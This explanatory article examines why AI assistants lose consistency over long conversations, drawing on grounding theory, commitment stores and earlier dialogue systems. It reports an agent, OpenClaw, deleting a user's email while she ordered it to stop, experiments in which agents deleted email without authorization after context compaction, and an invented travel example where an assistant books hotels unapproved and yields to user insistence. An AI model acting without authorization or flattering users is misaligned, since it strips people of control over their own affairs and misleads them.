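# Keeping AI assistants consistent across conversation turns: what research on dialogue grounding explains

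## What does it mean for an assistant to stay consistent over a conversation?

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language and, more and more, carries out tasks for them, such as writing software, sorting email or booking travel. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many tests of these models use a single exchange, one question and one answer. Actual use is messier. People state a task, add a condition, change their minds, wander off to another subject and come back, and whether the last reply is any good depends on all of it. Consistency over a conversation means that an assistant's later replies respect what earlier turns established, for as long as it remains in force. (A turn is one message by one party.)

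Assistants that do well in a single exchange often fail to stay consistent over a conversation. They stop following instructions, act on ones the user has withdrawn, treat their own suggestions as already agreed, give up correct claims when a user objects, or stop acting in the character their developers gave them.

### What the model receives at each turn

Unlike a person, a chat model does not carry a conversation in memory from one turn to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model assembles a single text. It starts with the system prompt, which is the instructions a developer or business places before the conversation, followed by every message so far in order, each labeled with who wrote it. The model processes the whole text and produces a reply. At the next turn, the software assembles the text again, adding that reply and the user's next message.

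Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, calls this arrangement "stateless". By default, the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI uses the same word for its own models. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, but that only changes who keeps the transcript. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier text as input at every turn.

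So there is no separate record of what the user and assistant agreed. If a user names one budget and later a smaller one, the transcript contains both, and the model has to work out at each turn which one applies. The assistant's past messages are also just text in the transcript. Anthropic tells developers that they may write those messages themselves, so a model can receive a promise it never produced. The model receives the system prompt only if the software sends it. With OpenAI's stored conversations, top-level instructions apply only to the request that supplies them. If an assistant seems to have forgotten its role, the software may have left the role out.

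OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires a "mutually understood" scope before an assistant acts on its own. The scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The document recommends keeping this scope in a structured record, with fields such as a maximum cost. A developer can build such a record, but the bare chat interface doesn't have one.

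The text must also fit in the model's context window, which limits how much a single request can hold, including the reply. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT truncates a conversation that has grown too long, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. The other common method is compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says that response quality falls as a conversation grows, which is a second reason to compact it. The model loses any details from the older turns that the summary omits. OpenAI's version returns the compacted history encrypted, so a developer cannot simply read it to check what was kept.

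In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began clearing out the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, and kept going while she typed orders to stop. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Fortune (2026) and many other outlets covered the incident. Yue's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, was that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which summarizes the earlier conversation, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

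Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in an experiment. They told an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to", and let the text grow past 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before compacting it into a summary. They then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that didn't authorize any action. The agent deleted no email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the condition.

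The researchers also tried repeating the condition right after compaction, with the same summary in place. Deletions still occurred in 13 sessions, so missing text cannot be the only cause. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. A summary like that conflicts with the condition even when the condition is repeated.

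*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar bias in records of real programming sessions. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files from disk, but much of what the user told it exists only in the conversation.

### A trip to Lisbon

In an invented example of where things can go wrong, a company in Berlin uses an assistant to plan staff travel. In the system prompt, the company instructs it to be careful and courteous and to book nothing without the user's approval. Three German colleagues and one Swiss want to spend two nights in Lisbon.

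| Turn | What happens | What could go wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| 1, user | Sets a budget of 2,000 euros and asks for vegetarian meals | |
| 2, assistant | Sends a plan, notes that nobody needs a visa, promises a running total with every change | |
| 3, user | Cuts the budget to 1,500 euros | |
| 4, assistant | Sends a cheaper plan and offers to book refundable hotels itself | It plans for 2,000 euros again |
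| 5, user | Ignores the offer and asks to add a dinner on the first evening | |
| 6, assistant | Adds a restaurant | It picks a steakhouse; it leaves out the running total; it books the hotels |
| 7, user | Announces that the Swiss colleague needs a visa, because Switzerland is outside the EU | |
| 8, assistant | Replies that Swiss citizens need no visa for a short trip to Portugal | It contradicts what it wrote at turn 2 |
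| 9, user | Insists, with no new reason | |
| 10, assistant | Holds to its answer, politely | It agrees that she needs a visa; it drops the careful planner's manner and starts to flatter |

Ten turns fit easily in a current model's context window, and a good assistant might well stay consistent throughout. In practice, the same events may be hundreds of messages apart, with the context compacted once or twice in between.

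### Instructions, claims and character

Three different things have to hold in this conversation, and an assistant can keep one while losing another.

The most obvious things an assistant must stay consistent with are the user's and the company's instructions. Wang and colleagues study lasting instructions, which they call side constraints. These determine how the system may pursue a task without changing its goal, and they apply until the user revises or revokes them or their scope runs out. Vegetarian meals are one example. The steakhouse at turn 6 is a failure of persistence, which is the share of instructions still in force that a reply obeys. Going back to 2,000 euros at turn 4 is relapse, which differs from forgetting because the assistant uses the wrong version of something the user wrote.

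The hotel booking breaks the company's rule, and it also rests on an agreement that never happened. The assistant made an offer, the user didn't respond to it, and the assistant went ahead as if the user had agreed. This is false common ground. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation take each other to accept for the purposes of that conversation. The *Model Spec* gives an assistant's own messages no authority, so the assistant's offer could not authorize the booking.

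Failures like these turn up in ordinary use. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified six recurring mechanisms behind failed conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, including forgetting an early constraint, reusing a value the user has replaced, and acting without authorization. In a fresh sample, 47.5% of the 1,354 dialogues with a substantive problem matched one of the six, and most of the rest involved other kinds of error, such as invented facts or broken tools. The sample came from conversations already flagged as suspicious, so the figure does not show how often assistants fail overall. Some constraints do not look like instructions. In one of their test dialogues, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than forty turns later, asks for flowers for the home. Suggesting lilies would be wrong because they are toxic to cats.

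An assistant is also bound by its own claims and promises, which are public commitments until it withdraws them. The missing running total at turn 6 breaks a promise, and a reversal on visas at turn 8 would be a self-contradiction. Many contradictions are much harder to spot. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with planted flaws, has assistants change a "primary factor" in one turn to "one of several factors" in a later one. A reply can also abandon a commitment without contradicting anything. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) distinguished the two kinds of error with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold together. Once the models had received structured feedback, they rarely contradicted themselves, and most of the remaining errors were internally consistent answers that no longer matched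 what had been settled in earlier turns. A new Lisbon itinerary with correct sums but a different hotel from the one the user chose would be such an error.

Consistency also applies to an assistant's role and character, which come partly from the system prompt (here, the role of a careful planner) and partly from training. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company intends for them. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for gradual movement away from the assigned or default character, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews several studies that report it. An assistant can be consistent in character but not in facts, or the reverse. The Lisbon planner, for example, could stay courteous throughout and still be wrong about visas. *OSPD* (2026), a training method for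 role-playing models, has a judge give separate scores for a character's stable personality, the coherence of its factual claims and the continuity of its style. A dialogue passes only if all three scores reach 70.

### Drift and warranted change

To be useful, an assistant has to change some things during a conversation. It has to adopt the 1,500 euro figure at turn 3, and if it had been wrong about visas, it should say so. Drift is change without a good reason in the conversation, and what counts as a good reason depends on what is changing.

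Whether a new instruction should replace an earlier one depends on the authority behind each. Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so the user can lower a budget they set themselves but cannot override a conflicting instruction from the developer. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject or is following up, the assistant should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, so it should keep meals vegetarian after the dinner request at turn 5. The assistant's role can also legitimately change. For example, a user who asks it to play a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.

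When an assistant changes a factual answer, the test of consistency is whether evidence justifies the change. Evaluations have often measured this crudely. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), criticizes an earlier evaluation for counting every change of answer as sycophantic, including justified corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer after a user proposes a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?", from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence. Across four small open models, the average rate of yielding ranged from 17% to 74%, and the average rate of updating from 54% to 64%.

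The researchers found it hard to train a model to resist pressure while still updating on good evidence. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, it yielded 33 percentage points less often, but it also updated on good evidence about 50 points less often. Training for both aims at once reduced the problem but did not remove it. Larger models may be better at telling pressure from evidence. Still, this result is a reason not to judge an assistant by how rarely it changes its answer.

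All four models also updated less often when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion. Some caution is reasonable because users are often mistaken, but a user's report can be evidence. If the user at turn 9 had written that the Portuguese consulate had just asked the Swiss colleague for a visa, the assistant would have had a reason to recheck its answer, perhaps by asking exactly what the consulate had said. Insistence alone gives it no such reason. The researchers could sort their cases because they knew the right answers beforehand, but an assistant in the middle of a conversation has to judge the user's reason without knowing the answer.

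### The question and the rival explanations

Task difficulty does not explain all of these failures. *TurnFlow* (2026) took tasks that models consistently failed over several turns and put all the user's facts, constraints and the final question into a single prompt. Models could then solve a substantial share of the tasks, so something in the course of the conversation had caused those failures. There are several possible causes.

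The central question is whether grounding theory explains why assistants become inconsistent. If it does, they fail because they skip the joint work, such as acknowledging, checking and correcting, that people use to establish that they understand each other well enough to go on. A second explanation is that the model's attention to early instructions fades as more text follows them, so they influence its output less. A third is that a model built to continue text imitates patterns already in the transcript, including its own mistakes. A fourth is that models learn mostly from single exchanges and so get little practice at staying consistent over many.

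*TurnFlow*'s result doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because a single prompt removes the distance between instruction and question, the assistant's earlier replies, and the back-and-forth all at once. The Lisbon trip helps a little to distinguish them. Fading attention explains the steakhouse at turn 6 reasonably well, at least if the conversation is long. It explains the hotels much less well, because the offer is only two messages old and the problem is that nobody accepted it.

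## How do people reach and keep common ground?

In the Lisbon example, the assistant offered to book hotels, the user replied about a dinner, and the assistant booked the hotels. To explain why the user hadn't agreed to this, we need to know how one person's words become something both people can rely on. Philosophers and psychologists have worked on this question since the 1960s, mostly by studying conversations between people.

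### Common ground and the context set

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines common ground by acceptance, which means treating something as true for some purpose. According to Stalnaker (2002), *Common Ground*, a proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. The simplest account instead requires everyone to believe the proposition, believe that the others believe it, and so on. Stalnaker found this too strict, because people often go along with things they don't believe. In his example, Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" at a cocktail party. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he can tell whom she means and lets it pass. It is doubtful that anyone really holds an endless series of beliefs about what others accept or believe,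 and many theorists settle for a handful of levels, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024).

Common ground belongs to the group, but each speaker can only act on what they believe it to be. Stalnaker calls these beliefs the speaker's presuppositions. When two people's presuppositions differ, as they do in false common ground, the context is "defective" in his terms, and it can stay that way without either of them noticing.

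The context set is the set of possible situations that the common ground leaves open. Suppose two travelers haven't settled whether a museum opens on Mondays or whether it will rain. That leaves four kinds of situation. If one traveler asserts that the museum is closed on Mondays, the two kinds in which it opens drop out. In his 1978 paper on assertion, excerpted in Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion*, Stalnaker adds that the set shrinks "provided that there are no objections from the other participants". In *Assertion Revisited*, he accordingly calls an assertion a proposal to exclude possibilities, and the other party can reject it.

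### From an utterance to a contribution

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer thought that a listener's failure to object was not enough to establish common ground. If Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", Bob may fail to object because he didn't hear her, or because he thinks she means Diane when she means Connie. Ann then adds one thing to what she takes to be common ground, while Bob adds something else or nothing. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that people look for positive evidence of understanding as well as signs of trouble, a process it calls grounding.

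Their model divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker presents an utterance to a partner. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker takes that evidence as good enough. The contribution is complete when the speaker and partner meet the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the partner has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

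One of Clark and Schaefer's examples comes from the London-Lund corpus of casual British conversations, which researchers taped secretly. One man asks another how much time Norman gets off work. The second man says "pardon", so the first asks again. The second man says "oh" and answers that it is only Friday and Monday, and the first murmurs "m". By Clark and Schaefer's account, the first man had not yet managed to ask his question when he first spoke the sentence, though the usual account says he had. He could be confident that he had asked it only when he heard an answer that fitted. If the second man had answered with Norman's monthly pay, both men would have found out that he had misunderstood the question.

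A listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words, may have heard the words without understanding them, or may have understood. Replying "Pardon?" shows the speaker which of these happened. When someone asks what to do about "this boy" and the partner replies "Duveen?", the speaker only has to confirm the name, not repeat the whole question. Some misunderstandings become clear only from the reply, so acceptance is provisional until the first speaker has had a chance to object to it. In one conversation, a speaker asks who evaluates a property, is told that the building society's surveyor does, and has to explain that he meant who sets the asking price.

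Clark and Schaefer list five main kinds of positive evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column applies them to the Lisbon chat.

| Evidence | What the listener does | In the Lisbon chat |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps looking and listening | None, because the assistant cannot see the user reading |
| Relevant next contribution | Answers, or builds on the last point | The user asks to add a dinner to the new plan |
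| Acknowledgment | Nods or says "uh huh" | "OK" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they understood, for example by paraphrasing | "So that's 500 less than before" |
| Display | Repeats the words exactly | "1,500 euros" |

How much evidence of being understood a speaker needs depends on what is at stake. Someone telling a story about a wedding may need only a murmur, while someone reading out a phone number expects to hear it back. Listeners often give such evidence. In one analysis of the same corpus that Clark and Schaefer cite, questioners followed an answer with something like "m" 41% of the time. In another, listeners to long turns gave an acknowledgment after a median of nine words.

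If every acceptance is itself an utterance, it seems to need accepting too, and so on forever. Clark and Schaefer reply that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, someone reads out a book number, the partner repeats it, the first person says "yes", and the partner says thanks and moves on. Traum, who later built computational versions of the model, doubts that every acceptance needs accepting. His working hypothesis is that utterances that only respond to an earlier one need no acknowledgment.

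"Acceptance" can mean accepting an utterance as understood or agreeing to what it proposes. Clark and Schaefer mostly mean the first. Bob can understand that Ann is inviting him to dinner and still not want to go. Offers, invitations and requests also call for a yes or no, and the matter stays open until the other person gives one.

People often don't say whether they accept a proposal. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, a study of real problem-solving conversations, reports that the speakers frequently had to infer this from their partner's next contribution.

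*Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue* lists going on to the next topic as one way people signal acceptance, but going on is weak evidence. In one of Clark and Schaefer's conversations, a listener asks the name of a boy the speaker has mentioned, and the speaker carries on about other pupils. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the listener tried to ask a question and failed. A next contribution counts as accepting a question only if it responds to that question.

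### What the medium costs

All this checking takes effort, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, stress that people try to minimize the combined effort of both parties. A speaker who can't think of a name may say "what's his name" and let the partner supply it, because that takes the pair less effort than a long pause followed by a perfect sentence.

What counts as cheap depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan describe eight properties that a medium may have:

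- The parties share a place.
- They can see each other.
- They can hear each other.
- They receive each message roughly as the other produces it.
- They can both send at once.
- Their turns stay in order.
- They can reread earlier messages.
- They can revise a message before sending it.

Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties, and email has only the last two. Each missing property makes some grounding techniques harder to use. A well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort on the phone, but when two people are typing to each other, it is hard to time and may interrupt. When changing speakers takes a lot of effort, people try to do more within a single turn.

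A text chat with an assistant keeps turns in order and lets the user reread and revise. It lacks the nods and murmurs that people use for much of their grounding in speech, so a user has to send a whole message to show understanding. Clark and Brennan's account therefore predicts long turns with little acknowledgment, and more misunderstandings that are noticed late. This prediction applies to people as much as to software, since both use the same medium.

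How people check understanding also depends on their purpose. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the phone number back more than 70% of the time. Two people in the same conversation can have different criteria for when something has been understood. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who is teaching a five-year-old boy to work a machine and keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied.

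### Scores and commitments

A set of open possibilities doesn't capture some differences between the things people do with words. If Barney promises Betty to mow the lawn, one could delete every possibility in which he doesn't mow it. But a prediction that he will mow it would delete the same possibilities, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the set no longer distinguishes promising from asserting.

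The philosopher David Lewis proposed a richer record in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). A baseball game has a score at every point, including runs, outs and the half of the inning, and rules determine how each play changes it. Conversation also has a score, which includes what the parties presuppose, which objects are most prominent (and so what "the dog" refers to), how precisely people are speaking, and what is permitted. Unlike a baseball score, it tends to adjust so that whatever someone has just said counts as correct play. Lewis called this accommodation.

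The philosopher Charles Hamblin suggested in *Fallacies* (1970) that each party to an argument has a commitment store, a public list of the statements that party has to stand by. In one of his systems, a statement goes into the speaker's store at once, and also into the hearer's unless the hearer's next move denies it or asks why. A speaker who is asked why has to defend the statement or explicitly withdraw it, which deletes it from the speaker's own store.

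Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They separate assertions, which a speaker must defend on request, from concessions, which a speaker grants for the sake of argument. They think the rules for retracting a commitment depend on the kind of dialogue. In their permissive form of persuasion dialogue, the parties may retract quite freely, though someone who drops a claim while keeping others that imply it must resolve the conflict. In the rigorous form, they cannot retract concessions.

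A commitment differs from a belief because it binds a person whatever they privately think. A liar, for example, is committed to a claim without believing it. People can also share a belief without anyone being committed to it. When a driver stopped for speeding asks whether there is "any way we can settle this right now", both he and the officer understand that he is suggesting a bribe, but he hasn't committed himself to anything he couldn't deny. Beliefs can also change with the evidence without any announcement, while a commitment lasts until someone openly withdraws it.

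Commitments also hold between particular people. The encyclopedia writes C*xy*(*p*) for "*x* is committed to *y* that *p*" and defends a principle of acceptance: if C*xy*(*p*), then C*yx*(C*xy*(*p*)). For example, Fred's promise to Wilma that he will mow the lawn binds him only if Wilma is committed to treating him as bound. If she dismisses the promise because he has never mown the lawn before, she can't hold him to it. Acknowledging someone's commitment is different from sharing it. Barney can accept that Fred stands by his claim to have seen a squirrel on the roof without endorsing the claim himself.

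### Tangrams, loafers and overhearers

The best-known experiment on grounding uses tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of students with an opaque screen between them and gave each student the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order and helped the other, the matcher, arrange theirs the same way. The pairs could talk freely, and they did the task six times, with a new order each time.

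At first, directors needed about 41 words to describe each figure, and matchers immediately accepted only 18% of the opening descriptions. One director said a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", with two arms stuck out in front. By the sixth round, it had become "the ice skater", and directors needed about eight words per figure. The short name works because the pair arrived at it together. Krauss and Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions less when the listener could not respond, though practice alone could also shorten them.

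Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested how firmly people keep to such names in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996). Pairs again matched cards, this time with everyday objects. When a set held several shoes, "shoe" didn't identify which one, so a pair might settle on "loafer". The experimenters then switched to a set with only one shoe. "Shoe" would now have been enough, but directors often kept saying "loafer", especially if the pair had used the name many times. They were more likely to go back to "shoe" with a new partner. Brennan and Clark called the shared name a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two people about how to think of a thing.

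People understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they only overhear it, even if they hear every word. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had overhearers listen to recordings of pairs doing the tangram task and try to arrange the figures themselves. The original matchers placed nearly all the figures correctly. Overhearers who came in after the early rounds, and so missed the pairs working out names for the figures, got only about two in three. Those who listened from the beginning got somewhat under nine in ten. They had heard everything the matchers heard, but they couldn't ask "which one?", and the director moved on when the matcher was ready, whether or not they were.

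### Convergence without negotiation

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod offered the main rival account in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (2004). They agree that people in conversation converge but think that most of this convergence is automatic. Hearing a word or a sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it next, an effect psychologists call priming. Convergence at one level encourages convergence at others, so two people who use the same words and sentence structures also come to picture the situation in the same way. In their view, speakers need to reason about what they mutually believe only when something goes wrong.

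There is good evidence for priming. In an experiment by Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000), participants took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. They tended to copy the structure of the partner's last sentence without negotiating over it. For instance, they were more likely to say that someone "gave a banana to the sailor" than "gave the sailor a banana" if the partner had just used the first structure. An earlier study by Garrod and Anderson also found that pairs guiding each other through a maze settled on a common way of describing positions with very little explicit discussion.

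Studies also suggest that people often forget what their partner can and cannot see. Horton and Keysar (1996) had speakers describe a figure next to a comparison object that the listener sometimes couldn't see. Speakers with enough time mostly avoided relying on the hidden object, but those in a hurry relied on it, for example by calling a circle "small" when the listener had nothing to compare it with. Listeners make the same mistake. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had each participant hide an object, such as a roll of tape, in a bag. A director who did not know what was in the bag then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see. About seven in ten participants reached for the bag at least once across four such trials.

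Defenders of grounding have replied by citing effects that depend on who is talking. In Metzing and Brennan (2003), a partner agreed with a participant on a name for an object, then suddenly used a different one. Participants were slow to find the object, but not in the same way when a newcomer used the new name. Simple priming by words should not depend on who says them. Other results suggest that speakers monitor their partners as they talk. In Clark and Krych (2004), directors told builders how to assemble Lego models. Pairs worked much more slowly when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace, and builders who had only taped instructions made many more errors. Directors who could see the blocks often changed a sentence halfway through in response to what the builder was doing.

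Grounding theory and the automatic alignment account are closer than they seem. Grounding theory doesn't require speakers to work out everything their partner knows before speaking. By Clark and Brennan's reasoning, it often takes less effort to say something slightly self-centered and let the partner ask. Pickering and Garrod allow for deliberate repair. But automatic alignment can't supply consent, because two people can be primed to use the same words, and make the same mistake, without either agreeing to anything. This lack of agreement matters for a hotel booking, though hardly for naming tangrams.

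### Accepting and retracting on the way to Lisbon

When the user cuts the budget to 1,500 euros and the assistant sends a cheaper plan, the plan is good evidence that the assistant has understood. The user then builds on that plan by asking for a dinner to be added. The new budget is now common ground, even though neither of them explicitly agreed to it.

The same message is much weaker evidence that the user wants the hotels booked. The assistant's offer called for a yes or a no, and the user gave neither. Moving on shows at most that the user has read the plan and is content to keep working on it, though it may signal acceptance in other cases. Even "Great, and add a dinner" would be ambiguous, because "great" could refer to the plan or the booking. The offer commits the assistant to book if the user asks, but doesn't commit the user to anything.

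When people are unsure whether they understand each other, what they do about it depends on the stakes. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes two people, Don and Michael, who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If Michael doesn't answer, Don may telephone, depending on how much time he has. An assistant that is unsure whether to book hotels has a stronger reason to check, because the user could lose money rather than miss a dinner, and it can do so with one line, "Shall I book the hotels too?"

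Retraction works differently for each thing the parties have put on record. The user could replace the budget without asking anyone, although the assistant still had to show that it had noticed. Clark and Schaefer observe that when people stop presupposing something, they know they have stopped, and that knowledge joins the common ground. An assistant that relapses to the old figure fails to use that knowledge. The parties must also reconsider anything that depended on the old figure, such as an expensive hotel.

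The assistant promised the user a running total, and it can't cancel that promise by saying nothing. The visa claim is an assertion, so the assistant may withdraw it if it finds that it was wrong, as long as it does so openly. When the user insists that the Swiss colleague needs a visa, Hamblin's rules keep the assistant's claim out of the user's commitment store but leave it in the assistant's own. The assistant must then give a reason for its claim, and it can keep the claim if the reason is sound. Their common ground then includes the fact that they disagree about the visa.

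## How did earlier dialogue systems keep track of what had been said and agreed?

Before large language models, a program that booked trains or found restaurants kept an explicit record of the conversation. Its designers decided in advance what the record could contain and wrote or trained the rules for changing it. Some designers had read Clark and Schaefer closely and built parts of grounding theory into their software. They also had a practical reason to care about understanding, because most of these systems took speech, often over the telephone, and speech recognizers made a lot of mistakes.

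### Grounding acts

David Traum developed a computational theory of grounding in his 1994 thesis, and it became part of an agent that planned rail freight with a person. He needed a theory that a program could use during a conversation. Traum explains in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that Clark and Schaefer's model was poorly suited to this because nobody can tell that a presentation is complete until the next utterance arrives. If one speaker says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and the partner then says "ok", that makes one contribution. If the partner says "ok" after each half, it makes two. A program that has received only the first half can't determine which case applies, but it still has to decide what to do.

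Traum's solution was to replace the two phases with seven grounding acts, each small enough for a single utterance to perform.

| Grounding act | What it does |
|---|---|
| Initiate | Opens a new unit of content |
| Continue | Adds related content to an open unit |
| Acknowledge | Shows or claims understanding of what the partner said |
| Repair | Corrects a possible misunderstanding |
| Request repair | Signals a lack of understanding |
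| Request acknowledgment | Asks the partner to acknowledge |
| Cancel | Abandons the unit, which can then no longer become grounded |

Together these acts build a discourse unit, a piece of content that enters the common ground as a whole. A unit is always in one of seven states. It is in the start state until someone opens it, then moves to a state in which it needs the partner's acknowledgment. Three more states cover repairs, depending on who must make the repair and who must then acknowledge it. The last two are "grounded" and "dead". A table lists the next state for each possible act, so after every utterance the program can look up what is still missing.

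In the Lisbon trip, the user opens a unit by cutting the budget to 1,500 euros. If the assistant asks whether that is per person, it is requesting a repair, which the user must then provide. The user answers that the budget is for the whole group, and the unit again needs the assistant's acknowledgment. The assistant acknowledges it by sending a plan that costs 1,450 euros in total, and the unit is grounded.

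In this model, "grounded" is only a best guess, and for a while either party can reopen the unit with another repair. Waiting for certainty would be pointless, because Traum cites proofs that no number of acknowledgments can guarantee perfect mutual belief when messages may get lost.

Traum avoided the ambiguous word "acceptance" for his acknowledgments because they show only understanding. A unit that contains an offer can therefore be grounded before the offer is answered. He also proposed testing whether a reply shows understanding by asking whether it would have made sense if the earlier utterance had never occurred. A bare "yes" would not, so it is strong evidence that the listener understood a question. The user's request to add a dinner in Lisbon would have made just as much sense without the assistant's offer to book hotels, so it is weak evidence that the user even read the offer.

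Traum lists several limits of the theory. It treats content as either grounded or not, although understanding comes in degrees. The number of acts depends on how one divides speech into utterances, and the model covers only conversations between two parties.

### The information state

A dialogue system has to track more than grounding. In *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit* (2000), Larsson and Traum offered a general way to build the whole record, which they called the information state. This is the information that distinguishes one dialogue from others, including what earlier actions added and what motivates the next action. They also mention the name "conversational score", which is close to Lewis's term.

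A designer who uses their approach specifies five things: what the record contains, how the program represents it, which dialogue moves can change it, the rules for updating it, and a strategy for choosing among rules that apply. In their sample system, the record has a private part, which holds the system's beliefs and agenda, and a shared part, which holds propositions the system assumes both parties believe, the questions under discussion, and the latest move. The only moves are asking and answering.

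In their example, the system asks where the user wants to go and the user replies "Malvern". At the start, the agenda contains one item, raising the question of the destination, and a rule selects the matching question. Once the system has asked it, a second rule checks that the latest move asked this question and that the top agenda item was to raise it. The rule then removes the item from the agenda and adds the question to those under discussion. When the user replies, a third rule checks that the reply answers the topmost open question, removes that question, and adds the destination to the shared beliefs. The open question allows the system to interpret a single place name as a complete answer.

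In this simple version, "Malvern" enters the shared part immediately. If the recognizer had misheard the name, the shared part would have contained something the user never said. Other systems of this type kept new content separate until an acknowledgment grounded it, and some also recorded obligations, such as the duty to address a question. The framework leaves these choices to the designer. For the Lisbon trip, a designer could add a list of offers awaiting an answer and a rule that the system can book an offer only after the user accepts it. The assistant's promise of a running total could go into the same record.

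### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers could reduce the damage from speech recognition errors by having the system check what the user had said. With explicit confirmation, the system asked a question only to check, such as "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" With implicit confirmation, it built the check into its next question, such as "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?"

In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (2001), Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues studied 120 calls that 20 people made to two Dutch train timetable systems. One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked what day they wanted to travel to Winsum. The caller kept repeating "Reuver", while the system later asked about Utrecht and then Zutphen.

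Implicit confirmation costs no extra turn when the system has heard correctly. When it hasn't, the user has to reject an assumption hidden in a question and also supply what the question asks for. The lengths of callers' replies reflect this extra work:

| Type of confirmation | Average reply when the system was right | Average reply when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.7 words | 3.4 words |
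| Implicit | 3.2 words | 7.1 words |

Even an explicit question didn't reliably produce a clear answer. When the system had something wrong, callers used "no" or a similar word only 57% of the time, and some gave the right information instead. This analysis excludes cases where callers let a wrong detail pass, by accident or on purpose.

Krahmer and colleagues recommended starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation at the first sign of trouble. Similarly, Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling in a speech dialog system* that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when nothing had gone wrong, and explicit confirmation when there was an error.

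A system can also recheck old information if it stores its confidence in that information. *Concept-level error handling in Higgins*, a chapter of Gabriel Skantze's 2007 thesis, describes a system that guides a pedestrian through a simulated city. It stores a confidence score for each detail, along with a history of when and how the user and system grounded it. In an invented dialogue, the user mentions a bus stop in front of him, but the system misrecognizes this as a bus stop on his right. Several turns later, the system finds that no place in the city fits everything it has recorded. It then searches its record for a low-confidence detail that the user never confirmed, and asks, "Do you really have a bus stop on your right?"

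### Belief as a probability

A system can keep several interpretations open instead of settling on one and attaching a confidence score. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, Jason Williams and Steve Young (2007) gave each possible user goal a probability, and these probabilities together make up the belief state. A partially observable Markov decision process is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden, as a caller's goal is from the system.

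In its general form, the rule for updating the belief state after each user turn is:

b′(s′) = k · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief that the user's goal is s, a is the system's last action, and o′ is what the recognizer reports. The sum accounts for the fact that the user may have changed goals since the last turn. The term before the sum is the likelihood, the probability of getting this report if the new goal is s′. The constant k makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

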